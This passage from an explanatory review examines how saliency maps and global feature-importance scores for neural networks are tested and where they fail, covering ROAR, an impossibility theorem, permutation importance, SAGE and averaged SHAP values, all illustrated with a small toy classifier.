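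They also argue that a faithful map should change only partly when the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't use a feature, the layers above them can't respond to it. In the small classifier, no hidden unit uses x3, so its attribution should remain zero whatever the output weights are. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one such layer in a ResNet-34, a common image classifier, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should also keep some similarity to the original map.

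A different test reversed the ranking. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions that each method ranked highest and measured the fall in the network's output. The output fell more for regions chosen by Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP than for those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. They acknowledge that blurring also creates unnatural images, so this ranking isn't definitive either. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether the weights affect the map at all, not to choose among methods that pass. Sarpong and Commey likewise call randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient.

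Whether a map passes the randomisation test can depend on the measure of similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer for medical images that produces its own explanatory map. After full randomisation, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, where 1 means identical up to scale. That score would suggest a clear failure, but the rank correlation between the two maps was negative, and their top tenths overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading here because smooth maps without negative values always resemble each other to some extent. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats the cascade test but, citing Binder and colleagues, replaces SSIM with comparisons of pixel rankings and local edge patterns.

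### Deleting pixels and retraining

If a map ranks pixels correctly, deleting the top ones should reduce the classifier's accuracy. But an image with many pixels deleted is unlike anything in the training data, and this alone may cause errors. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification remained in the damaged photographs.

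Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new network after every deletion:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop counts in the method's favour.

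Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three sets of photographs, training five networks for each setting. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of deletion, and none of them beat a simple edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, didn't help. Two variants did far better than a random ranking. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

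ROAR tests how well a new network can classify without the deleted pixels. When inputs are redundant, this doesn't show which ones the original network used, so the losing maps may still be better than guesses. In the small classifier, a perfect map would rank x1 above its copy, x3, but this would not improve the map's result on ROAR, because a retrained network can use x3 instead. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect accuracy to drop sharply once all the copies are deleted, which is one reason for testing several levels of deletion.

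Later experiments suggest another problem, which is that smoothing a map can by itself improve its ROAR result. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Deleting pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients did not reduce accuracy until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did much better, and another method, InputIBA, reached a similar level once its maps were smoothed.

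Smoothing can't add information about the network, because it uses only the finished map. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated 2026), Song, Cha and Seo investigated why smoothing helps. They first compared two kinds of random deletion on photographs of 200 bird species. One removes scattered pixels and the other removes a single rectangle, and neither uses the network. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks.

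| Share of image deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but not a missing head or wing. Blurry maps mark connected areas for deletion, so they have the same advantage as the rectangle. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of various methods on three datasets. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. ROAD is a later version of the benchmark, designed to stop the shape of the holes from revealing the class. Differences in blurriness between methods accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in their ROAR accuracy.

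They prove the general point with two coin tosses, where the first toss determines the class. Suppose the network sometimes relies on the second coin, and a map correctly shows this. Deleting the second coin leaves the class fully visible, so a rule that always deletes the first coin scores better, even though it ignores the network. This also casts doubt on the methods that scored best on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful variants tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels, so at least part of the variants' lead may come from the shape of the deleted area.

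### Changing the gradient but not the predictions

The gradient passed the randomisation tests, but it has another weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that input gradients can change without any change in what the classifier predicts. The reason lies in the last step, where a network turns the scores s_1, s_2, … of its classes into probabilities:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Adding the same function g(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of each softmax probability by exp(g(x)). This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g. Since g can be any function, a suitable choice can produce almost any gradient map.

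For example, suppose the small classifier gives class +1 its usual score and class -1 a score of 0. At (1, 1), the gradient of the class +1 score is (2, 2, 0). Adding 10·x3 to both scores changes it to (2, 2, 10). In the map, x3 now looks like the most important input, even though neither class's probability depends on it.

Training doesn't prevent such shifts if the loss depends only on the probabilities, as it usually does. The argument shows that these shifts are possible, but not that ordinary networks contain large ones. Explaining the difference between two class scores avoids the problem because g cancels. Explaining a probability also works, but it brings back the complication that led Simonyan and colleagues to prefer raw scores.

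### An impossibility theorem

The objections so far concern particular methods or tests. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result about a whole family of methods, which includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The family has two defining properties:

- **Completeness**, as before: the attributions add up to the score minus the baseline score, or minus its average if there are several baselines.
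- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem concerns users who want to know how the score responds when one feature changes by up to an amount δ. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether raising or lowering a figure would help. A hospital may want to know whether an X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark. Each user must decide between two hypotheses about the network from the attribution alone, such as that the score rises with the feature or that it falls.

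A simple example shows why the attribution may be useless for this. Take two models with one input, x, and explain both at x = 1 with a baseline of 0:

- Model A: f(x) = x
- Model B: f(x) = 4x - 6·relu(x - 0.5)

Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so by completeness the attribution is 1 for both. But near x = 1, model A's score has a slope of 1 and model B's has a slope of -2. An applicant who took the positive attribution as advice to increase x slightly would raise the score under A but lower it under B.

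The proof generalises this trick. Whatever the model does near the input, we can adjust it farther away until the attribution takes any value we choose. Linearity extends the argument from one feature to many. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the input can thus have the same attribution, and no rule for interpreting attributions can tell them apart. The theorem shows that a test's sensitivity (how often it detects the behaviour when present) and specificity (how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent) can't add up to more than 1 in the worst case, a total that tossing a coin already achieves.

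Attributions for the small classifier can lead to both of the mistakes covered by the theorem. At (1, 1), Integrated Gradients with baseline (-1, -1) assigns zero to both x1 and x2, although the score has a slope of 2 in each. At (1, -1), their Shapley values are both -1/2, although a slight change to either input doesn't affect the score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a similar misreading in an analysis of cancer trials, where Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure.

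The result depends on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to bend in the required way, which is true of relu networks but not of linear models. The result also concerns the worst case over all models in the class. Networks produced by training might be better behaved, and a user who knew in what way could do better than guessing.

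Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the network's actual response with the one the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image result is weaker evidence because each test changed a single pixel, and people don't normally use saliency maps to study single-pixel changes.

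These attributions are still correct despite the theorem, since the scores of models A and B are both 1 higher at the input than at the baseline. But one can't infer the effect of a small change from this difference. The gradient is a reliable guide to that effect if the change is small enough, and otherwise one can change the feature and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the score can't change too abruptly.

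### Evidence by absence

A saliency map can only highlight what is in the image, but a network may also rely on something being absent. The small classifier does this whenever it predicts class -1. h1 and h2, which detect agreement between x1 and x2, are then both inactive, so the gradient map is blank.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues study this in image classifiers in *What is Missing?* (2026). They define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's activation. To do this, a unit needs only a negative weight from another unit that detects the concept and some other source of positive input. In the small classifier, the constant term supplies the positive input for class -1, and h1 and h2 suppress it.

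They trained a tiny network to decide whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. For images without one, Integrated Gradients highlighted the other pixels, which were equally common in both classes, and nothing in the map indicated that green mattered. Their remedy, non-target attribution, explains a class's score on images from other classes. When they explained the "no green" score on an image with a green pixel, that pixel received a negative attribution.

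The same remedy works in the small classifier. The score for class -1 is the usual score with its sign reversed. At (1, 1) and (-1, -1), gradient times input gives x1 and x2 attributions of -2 each, which shows that agreement between them counts against class -1. Some ordinary methods also detect a pattern's absence if their reference data contain the pattern. Integrated Gradients therefore gives both inputs negative attributions at (1, -1) when the attributions are averaged over all four inputs as baselines, but not when the only baseline is (0, 0).

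Hesse and colleagues tested whether large networks encode absences by finding the image patches that activated each unit least and pasting them into a corner of the 100 images that activated it most. In VGG19, average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94, but only to 2.68 with a random patch. In a ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.03, but only to 0.16 with a random patch. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer. In several examples, features of a similar dog breed suppressed a unit that responded to one breed, which would help tell the two apart.

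Overlooking the effect of absent features can also spoil attempts to correct a network. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier of skin lesions on images in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it, and penalised the network for giving the patch any attribution in favour of "benign". They then tested it on images where the malignant lesions had the patches instead. It recognised only 17% of the malignant lesions, apparently because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising the patch's attribution for "malignant" as well raised this to 43%. The network was probably still using the patch, since it missed more than half of the malignant lesions when one was present. Hesse and colleagues nevertheless consider the bias removed, because accuracy on images without patches matched that of a network trained without the bias.

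### Do saliency maps give understanding of a network?

Philosophers have debated whether saliency maps, despite their limits, can give scientists enough understanding of a network. Emily Sullivan distinguishes understanding a model from using the model to understand something else, such as a disease. She argues that weak evidence connecting the model to the world, which she calls link uncertainty, holds scientists back in the second task, rather than ignorance of how the model works. A climate scientist doesn't need to know how a program computes factorials as long as it computes them correctly. She thinks that knowing how a neural network was trained and tested, together with indirect tools such as saliency maps, gives enough of an overview.

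Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reject the comparison with factorials because nobody can write down the function that a digit classifier computes, or even the one it ought to compute, the way anyone can write down the factorial function. There are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them.

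They give two reasons why saliency maps don't fill this gap. The first is that a map describes the network near one input, so it may take a huge number of maps to infer how the network behaves in general. The second, for which they cite Adebayo and colleagues, is that it is disputed whether the maps are right even about single inputs. Replies to those tests have weakened the second reason as stated, although the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues gives it new support. The first reason doesn't depend on these disputes. Four correct maps cover every input of the small classifier, but no collection of maps could cover every photograph.

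Part of the disagreement is about the word "understanding". Räz and Beisbart accept that a poorly understood network can suggest hypotheses and reveal correlations, and they count this as a modest kind of understanding. But they deny that such a network can explain why something happens, because it may predict well using features unrelated to the causes. Sullivan grants that saliency maps are approximate and don't reveal every dependency.

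Räz and Beisbart seem to have the stronger argument when the goal is explanation. They accept that a map can expose an unintended feature, but insist that a map that looks fine doesn't guarantee that the model is fine. For example, a map for the skin-lesion network's "malignant" prediction could highlight only the lesion even though the prediction depended on the absence of a patch.

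## How is the importance of an input to the whole classifier scored?

Most methods score an input's importance by removing it and measuring how much worse the classifier predicts across a dataset, so they measure "use" in terms of accuracy. As with SHAP, the removed input has to be replaced with something. When inputs are correlated, the choice of replacement can determine whether an input looks essential or worthless.

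### Permutation importance

The simplest replacement is the same feature's value from another example. Leo Breiman introduced this idea in 2001 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but it works for any classifier:

1. Compute the trained classifier's average loss on a set of labelled examples.
2. Shuffle the values of feature j among the examples and leave everything else in place.
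3. Compute the average loss again.

The importance of feature j is the increase in loss:

PI_j = (1/N) · Σ_n [L(y_n, f(x_n with feature j shuffled)) - L(y_n, f(x_n))]

Here N is the number of examples, y_n is the true class of example n, and L is the loss. If L is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, PI_j is the drop in accuracy.

In the small classifier, shuffling x1 leaves its value unchanged in about half of the examples and flips it in the rest, which reverses their predictions. Accuracy falls from 100% to about 50%. Shuffling x2 has the same effect, while shuffling x3 changes nothing because the network ignores it. Model reliance, the version that divides the new loss by the old one, is undefined here because the old loss is zero.

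An input with no effect on the score always gets a permutation importance of zero. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that in one special case, when the model predicts perfectly and the loss is squared error, permutation importance equals the average squared change in the prediction. For x1 in the small classifier, the score changes by 2 in half of the examples and not at all in the rest, so both quantities equal 2.

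The result also depends on the data. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, consider a model in which one input records whether a patient received a treatment. If every patient received it, shuffling that input changes nothing, even if the model would respond very differently to an untreated patient. They also reduce the randomness of a single shuffle by combining each example's value of the input with the remaining inputs of every other example and averaging the loss over all pairs.

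### Retraining without the input

Another option is to delete the feature from the data and train a new classifier. Amoukou and Brunel give the formula for this score, known as LOCO (leave out covariates):

LOCO_j = E[V(f(X), Y)] - E[V(f_-j(X), Y)]

The model f is the best predictor that uses all the features, and f_-j is the best one that doesn't use feature j. V measures how good a prediction is. For a classifier, V can be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so LOCO_j is again a loss of accuracy. In practice, two trained models stand in for the two best predictors.

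In the small classifier, retraining without x1 does not lower accuracy, because the new network can use x3 instead. Retraining without x3 does not lower accuracy either. Without x2, the best possible accuracy is 50%.

This score therefore measures what an input adds when all the others are available, which is close to "use" in the sense of information. It doesn't describe the original network, which relies completely on x1. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici call it "algorithm reliance" because the two models it compares share only the training algorithm.

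Redundancy among pixels can make the score useless for images. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) computed it for a network with two hidden layers that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The pixels together contain all the information about the digit, but removing any one of them hardly affected the retrained networks, so the scores were meaningless.

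### SAGE

Covert and colleagues' own method, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), avoids this problem by removing features in every possible combination. It uses Shapley values, as SHAP does, but divides up the classifier's performance over the whole data set instead of the score for one input. For a set S of known features, performance is

v(S) = E[L(f_∅, Y)] - E[L(f_S(X_S), Y)]

Here f_S(X_S) is the average prediction when the features in S have their actual values and the rest take substitute values. With no features known, this is the model's mean prediction, f_∅. So v(S) is how much knowing the features in S reduces the loss. A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value for v, and the SAGE values of all the features add up to the total reduction in loss.

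Since the number of subsets is usually too large, Covert and colleagues estimate the values by sampling:

1. Draw a labelled example and a random order of the features.
2. Start with the mean prediction and compute its loss.
3. Reveal the features one at a time. After each one, fill in the unknown features many times with sampled values, average the predictions, and compute the loss.
4. Credit each feature with the fall in loss when it is revealed.
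5. Repeat with new examples and orders, and average the credits.

The procedure also estimates its sampling error, and it can stop once the largest standard error is, for example, 1% of the range of the scores. Computing the same values by explaining each example separately took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs.

To test the scores, Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of random subsets of features and checked whether the sum of the scores in a subset predicted how well its model performed. The table gives the correlations. "One-feature models" scores each feature by how well a model predicts from that feature alone.

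| Score | Bank marketing | Bike demand | Credit quality | Breast cancer | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Permutation importance | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| One-feature models | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Retraining | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.26 | -0.04 | -0.45 |

Retraining clearly failed on the last three data sets, but SAGE showed no clear advantage over permutation importance, since their results agree to two decimal places. The subsets also varied in size, so part of each correlation may arise only because models with more features tend to do better. However, in a second test on the digits, networks retrained on the pixels SAGE ranked highest were the most accurate, but one-feature models were better at finding pixels that could be dropped.

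SAGE can also help find faults in data. Covert and colleagues tested this on the bank marketing data by shifting the month by one in one test set and recording the length of phone calls in the wrong unit in two others. Accuracy fell in each case, and comparing the SAGE values with those from clean data showed which feature was responsible.

### Sampling independently or given the other inputs

Like SHAP, SAGE can fill in unknown features by independent or conditional sampling. If x1 is unknown but x3 is +1, independent sampling sets x1 to +1 or -1 with equal chance, while conditional sampling always sets it to +1.

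For the small classifier, take squared error as the loss and +1 or -1 as the true class. With nothing known, the mean prediction is 0 and the loss is 1. With everything known, the loss is 0. In each order, a single feature brings the loss from 1 to 0 and receives all the credit:

| Order of revealing | Credit with independent sampling | Credit with conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | x2 | x2 |
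| x1, x3, x2 | x2 | x2 |
| x2, x1, x3 | x1 | x1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | x1 | x3 |
| x3, x1, x2 | x2 | x2 |
| x3, x2, x1 | x1 | x2 |

The two methods differ only when x2 and x3 are known and x1 is not, because conditional sampling then infers x1 from x3 and the prediction is perfect. Averaging over the six orders of the inputs gives x1, x2 and x3 scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 with independent sampling, and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 with conditional sampling. Averaging the absolute Shapley values of the individual predictions gives the same scores here, but in general it measures something else.

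Giving the unused x3 as much credit as x1 seems like an error if the score is supposed to describe the network. Yet Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional sampling and give three reasons:

- Of all predictions that use only the known features, the conditional average stays closest to the full model's predictions. A less faithful replacement could exaggerate the damage done by removing a feature.
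- It links the scores to information. If the classifier gives the true probability of each class and the loss is cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class), then v(S) is the mutual information between the class and the features in S.
- It never tests the model on combinations of values that can't occur.

The small example fits the information interpretation. The features together provide one bit of information about the class, and the scores, 2/3 for x2 and 1/6 for each of the two copies, add up to that bit.

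The main argument for independent sampling is that a feature the model ignores always gets a score of zero. Independent sampling is also much easier, because conditional sampling requires a second model of how the inputs depend on one another. Covert and colleagues therefore sample independently in their experiments, and acknowledge that the resulting scores reflect more of the model's mechanism and less of the information in each feature.

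Their example is race and postcode. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode but not race, and the two are correlated. Independent sampling gives race a score of zero, which correctly describes the formula but could falsely reassure an auditor worried about indirect discrimination. Conditional sampling can give race a positive score, which alerts the auditor but could suggest that the model uses race as an input. Neither score shows both whether the model uses race and whether its decisions are related to race. The choice between being true to the model and being true to the data remains open. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), whose *VARSHAP* method explains single predictions, sample independently for efficiency and describe the debate as lively.

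The same choice arises for permutation importance, which normally shuffles an input without regard to the others. The conditional version shuffles x1 only among examples that have the same values of x2 and x3. In the small classifier those examples all have the same x1, so the shuffle changes nothing. The scores for x1, x2 and x3 are then 0, 50 and 0 percentage points of accuracy, the same as from retraining.

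### Testing the classifier on impossible inputs

A stronger objection to free shuffling is that it creates inputs unlike any in the classifier's training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019, not connected with ROAR) gives the example of a model with inputs for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values makes men as likely as women to be marked pregnant. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations and may be arbitrary.

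They demonstrated the problem on simulated data with a known formula and a numerical output:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

All ten inputs range from 0 to 1, and only x1 and x2 are ever correlated. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units, and linear models on 2,000 examples, and repeated this 50 times. When x1 and x2 were uncorrelated, all three types of model ranked the inputs correctly. When their correlation was 0.9, the forests and the neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficients, and often above x9, which has a larger coefficient. The linear models still ranked the inputs correctly.

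A simpler simulation shows why. In it, the output was x1 plus noise, and x2 was an irrelevant input strongly correlated with x1. The data lay along a diagonal, but shuffling scattered the test points over the whole square. In the empty corners, the forests' predictions varied with x2 as well as x1, so x2 appeared to matter. When 100 neural networks were trained on such data, their predictions disagreed much more in the corners than near the diagonal, and such fluctuations can also inflate importance.

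This seems to affect some neural networks more than others. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input test with different software. The scores for x1 and x2 were again too high for their forests, but for their neural networks they were about the same as without correlation.

The two groups also disagree about how x1 should score. Hooker and Mentch compare the rankings with the coefficients, which measure each input's effect, so x1 should tie with x3. Borgonovo and colleagues compare the scores with the result of correct conditional sampling, which measures what x1 adds to the other inputs. That result falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when the correlation rises to 0.9, because x2 then supplies most of the same information. By this standard, x1 should score far below x3.

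Borgonovo and colleagues also trained models on Boston Housing, a data set of 506 records with 13 features that predict house prices. For a neural network, free shuffling gave access to highways a score about 300% higher than their restricted shuffling did. A gap of this kind doesn't prove that errors in extrapolation inflated the score, because a perfect model of the ten-input formula would show an even larger gap for x1 (0.1667 against 0.0332) without making any error outside the data. Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that extrapolation had little impact on their neural network, whose most important features stayed the same.

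The evidence from a linear regression with interaction terms is more convincing. Shuffling a zoning variable freely raised the squared error by about 220, although predicting the average price for every house would give an error of only about 84. Restricting the shuffling reduced the increase to 0.72. SHAP had a similar problem because it also mixes values from different houses. To explain a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), it used predictions as low as -1000.

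In the small classifier, shuffling x1 lowers accuracy only by creating impossible inputs. Whenever shuffling changes x1, it makes x1 differ from x3, which never happens in the data. The score still correctly reflects that this network depends on x1 and not on x3. Testing only possible inputs could not have revealed this, since x1 and x3 are always equal in them. Avoiding impossible inputs removes the risk of arbitrary answers, but then we can't tell which of two duplicate inputs a network uses.

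### Equally accurate classifiers that rely on different inputs

A score for one classifier may not hold for another that predicts just as well. In the small classifier, replacing x1 with x3 in the formulas for h1 and h2 gives a network that is also always right. So does replacing x1 with the average of x1 and x3. The three networks give the same output on every input that can occur, but free shuffling gives different results. The table shows each network's accuracy after shuffling each input.

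| Value combined with x2 | x1 shuffled | x2 shuffled | x3 shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| x3 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Average of x1 and x3 | 75% | 50% | 75% |

The 75% results depend entirely on how the network classifies impossible inputs. When x1 and x3 disagree, their average is zero, and the network predicts class -1 regardless of x2, so its prediction is right half the time.

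Fisher, Rudin and Dominici propose reporting the range of scores over all good models instead of one model's score. They begin with a class of models, such as all linear models, and a reference model. The models whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference form the Rashomon set, named after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Model class reliance is the range of model reliance, MR, within this set:

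MCR(ε) = [smallest MR in the set, largest MR in the set]

If the largest value is low, no good model in the class needs the input, and dropping it loses little accuracy. If the smallest value is high, every good model must rely on the input. In the small example, shuffling x1 lowers the accuracy of classifiers that are always right by 0 to 50 percentage points, depending on the classifier. Shuffling x2 always lowers it by 50 points, because it creates only inputs that can occur, and perfect classifiers agree on those. The ranges show that x2 is indispensable and x1 is replaceable. The original network's scores don't show this difference because they are equal for the two inputs.

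The range can also help when a model is secret. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici studied COMPAS, a proprietary system that some US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They trained flexible models to predict its scores from public records in Broward County, Florida, and calculated how much any accurate imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and unmeasured stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This assumes that at least one accurate imitation relies on these inputs to the same degree as COMPAS.

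The range is hard to obtain for neural networks because it requires finding the models with the highest and lowest reliance among all those that predict well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici left this as an open problem for networks. Training several networks and comparing their scores is easy, but it shows only part of the range, since training may never find some equally accurate models.

### What recent work recommends

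Borgonovo and colleagues advise against free shuffling altogether. Their preferred replacement builds on a proposal by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici and shuffles only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict:

1. Replace each feature's values with the values of a normal distribution that have the same ranks.
2. Predict feature j from the other features, and subtract the prediction to get a remainder for each example.
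3. Shuffle the remainders among the examples and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the feature's original scale.

The last step keeps every value within the range of the data. The new examples have exactly the right distribution if the features follow a joint normal distribution after the first step (that is, if a Gaussian copula describes their dependence), but real data may not meet this condition. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried a second restricted method, which generates artificial copies of the features called knockoffs. The score can depend heavily on which restricted method is used. For the zoning variable in the linear regression, knockoffs gave a score of 54, while their preferred method gave 0.72.

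Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional shuffling or retraining. In one version of retraining, the input stays in the training data with its values shuffled, so the new model has the same number of inputs as the old one. In their simulations, the conditional and retraining methods ranked the inputs in the same order. For a random forest trained on real data about bicycle rentals, temperature was important according to ordinary permutation importance but quite unimportant according to retraining with shuffled values.

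These methods all give low scores to inputs that share their information with others, so a user might discard several inputs that are jointly essential. Hooker and Mentch's most reliable check is to remove correlated inputs together and retrain. Treating x1 and x3 as a pair resolves the disagreement in the small classifier. Accuracy falls to 50% for all three networks in the table above, whether one shuffles the pair freely, shuffles it conditionally or retrains without it. However, the score no longer shows which member of the pair a network uses. Checking every pair also soon requires a lot of computation, since the 784 pixels of a digit image form 306,936 pairs.

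This check is still needed with SAGE. Sarpong and Commey warn that a high global Shapley value isn't by itself a reason to select a feature, and cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. The small classifier's conditional SAGE values are another counterexample. Keeping only features that score above 1/5 would leave only x2, and no classifier can do better than chance with that feature alone.

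The right score depends on the question. Free shuffling can show whether a particular network depends on an input, provided one checks how the network behaves on the unusual combinations it creates. Retraining can show whether a hospital could stop collecting a measurement. Conditional sampling can show what an input contributes beyond the others, if one can model their dependence well enough. For strongly correlated inputs, a group score should accompany the individual scores.

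### Building the scores into training

These methods all examine a finished model, but some researchers have tried to learn the importance scores while training the network. *ScoresActivation* (Covaci, Galiș and colleagues, 2025) gives each input i a trainable number s_i and converts these numbers to positive weights that add up to 1, using the same formula that turns class scores into probabilities. The network multiplies each input by its weight before passing it to the next layer. Training adjusts the numbers s_i along with the rest of the network, and the final weights serve as the importance scores, which take almost no time to read off.

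However, the next layer can undo the weighting. In the small classifier, suppose the importance weights of x1, x2 and x3 are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. If the hidden units multiply the weighted x1 and x2 by 100 times their original weights and still ignore x3, the network's output is the same as before on every input, but the unused x3 now has an importance of 98%. Training might not lead to such a solution, but the formula does not rule it out. Covaci and colleagues argue that the weights of irrelevant inputs shrink towards zero, but they assume a penalty that favours sparse scores, and the training losses they list for their experiments do not include one.

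For the same reason, the weights can depend on the units in which an input is measured. A network that receives age in months instead of years needs a weight only one twelfth as large to pass on the same signal. SAGE values don't change under such a conversion.

Covaci and colleagues found that a transformer was more accurate with the scores than without them on several small data sets. On three standard artificial data sets, the method's ranking of the inputs matched the true ranking only in part, but in more positions than a SHAP ranking did. On the data set whose output depends on four inputs, it correctly ranked the most important one first but included two irrelevant inputs in its top four. It matched the true ranking completely only on data that Covaci and colleagues had designed themselves, where SHAP did too. In that data, the relevant inputs ranged from 4 to 10 and the irrelevant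 ones from 0 to 1, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The correct ordering of the five relevant inputs is better evidence for the method, because those inputs had the same scale.

The claims about speed are inconsistent. The abstract reports 2 seconds for the method and 300 for SHAP, a factor of 150. The introduction calls the method about 150% faster, and the results section gives SHAP's time as roughly 12 seconds.

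Covaci and colleagues don't analyse correlated inputs, which are the hardest case for the other scores. Training could divide the weight between x1 and its copy x3 in any proportion without affecting accuracy. A user would still have to shuffle the finished network's inputs to find out which one it depends on.

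## Can local explanations be averaged into a global one?

Someone who has already explained thousands of predictions can get a global score for each feature by averaging its attributions, without retraining the network. Write φ_j(x_n) for the attribution of feature j in example n. The average can keep the signs or drop them:

signed average = (1/N) · Σ_n φ_j(x_n)

absolute average = (1/N) · Σ_n |φ_j(x_n)|

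It is now common to rank a model's inputs by their average absolute SHAP values. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) made this practical for models built from decision trees by introducing a fast way to compute exact Shapley values. This let the researchers explain every example in a medical data set.

Researchers also average local explanations of neural networks. In *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks*, Papry, Spinnato and colleagues (2026) explain networks that predict whether a 5G radio link will fail within a day. Each input is a set of measurements over time, so they sum each measurement's SHAP values, or their absolute values, over the time steps before averaging over examples.

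### What the two averages lose

The small classifier has only four possible inputs, so we can check both averages by hand. The table gives the results for x1.

| x1 | x2 | Gradient for x1 | Shapley value of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| +1 | -1 | 0 | -1/2 |
| -1 | +1 | 0 | -1/2 |
| -1 | -1 | -2 | 1/2 |
| Signed average | | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute average | | 1 | 1/2 |

The signed averages are zero, although flipping x1 always reverses the prediction. For Shapley values, this happens because they measure departures from the model's average score, which cancel out. If the inputs are independent and the reference data are the same as the examples explained, the signed average is zero for every feature of every model. With conditional sampling, this holds even for correlated inputs. A signed average of Shapley values is therefore informative mainly when the examples differ from the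 reference data, such as when comparing the patients of one ward with those of the whole hospital.

The absolute average avoids the cancellation but loses the direction of the effect. It also doesn't show that x1 matters only jointly with x2. In a model whose score is x1/2 + x2/2, the Shapley value of x1 is x1/2, so its signed average is 0 and its absolute average is 1/2, as in the small classifier. Yet raising x1 always raises this model's score by the same amount, while in the small classifier the direction of x1's effect depends on x2. The average gradients do differ between the two models. But a signed average gradient of 0 with a positive absolute average could also come from one input with a U-shaped effect, so it isn't a reliable sign of a joint effect.

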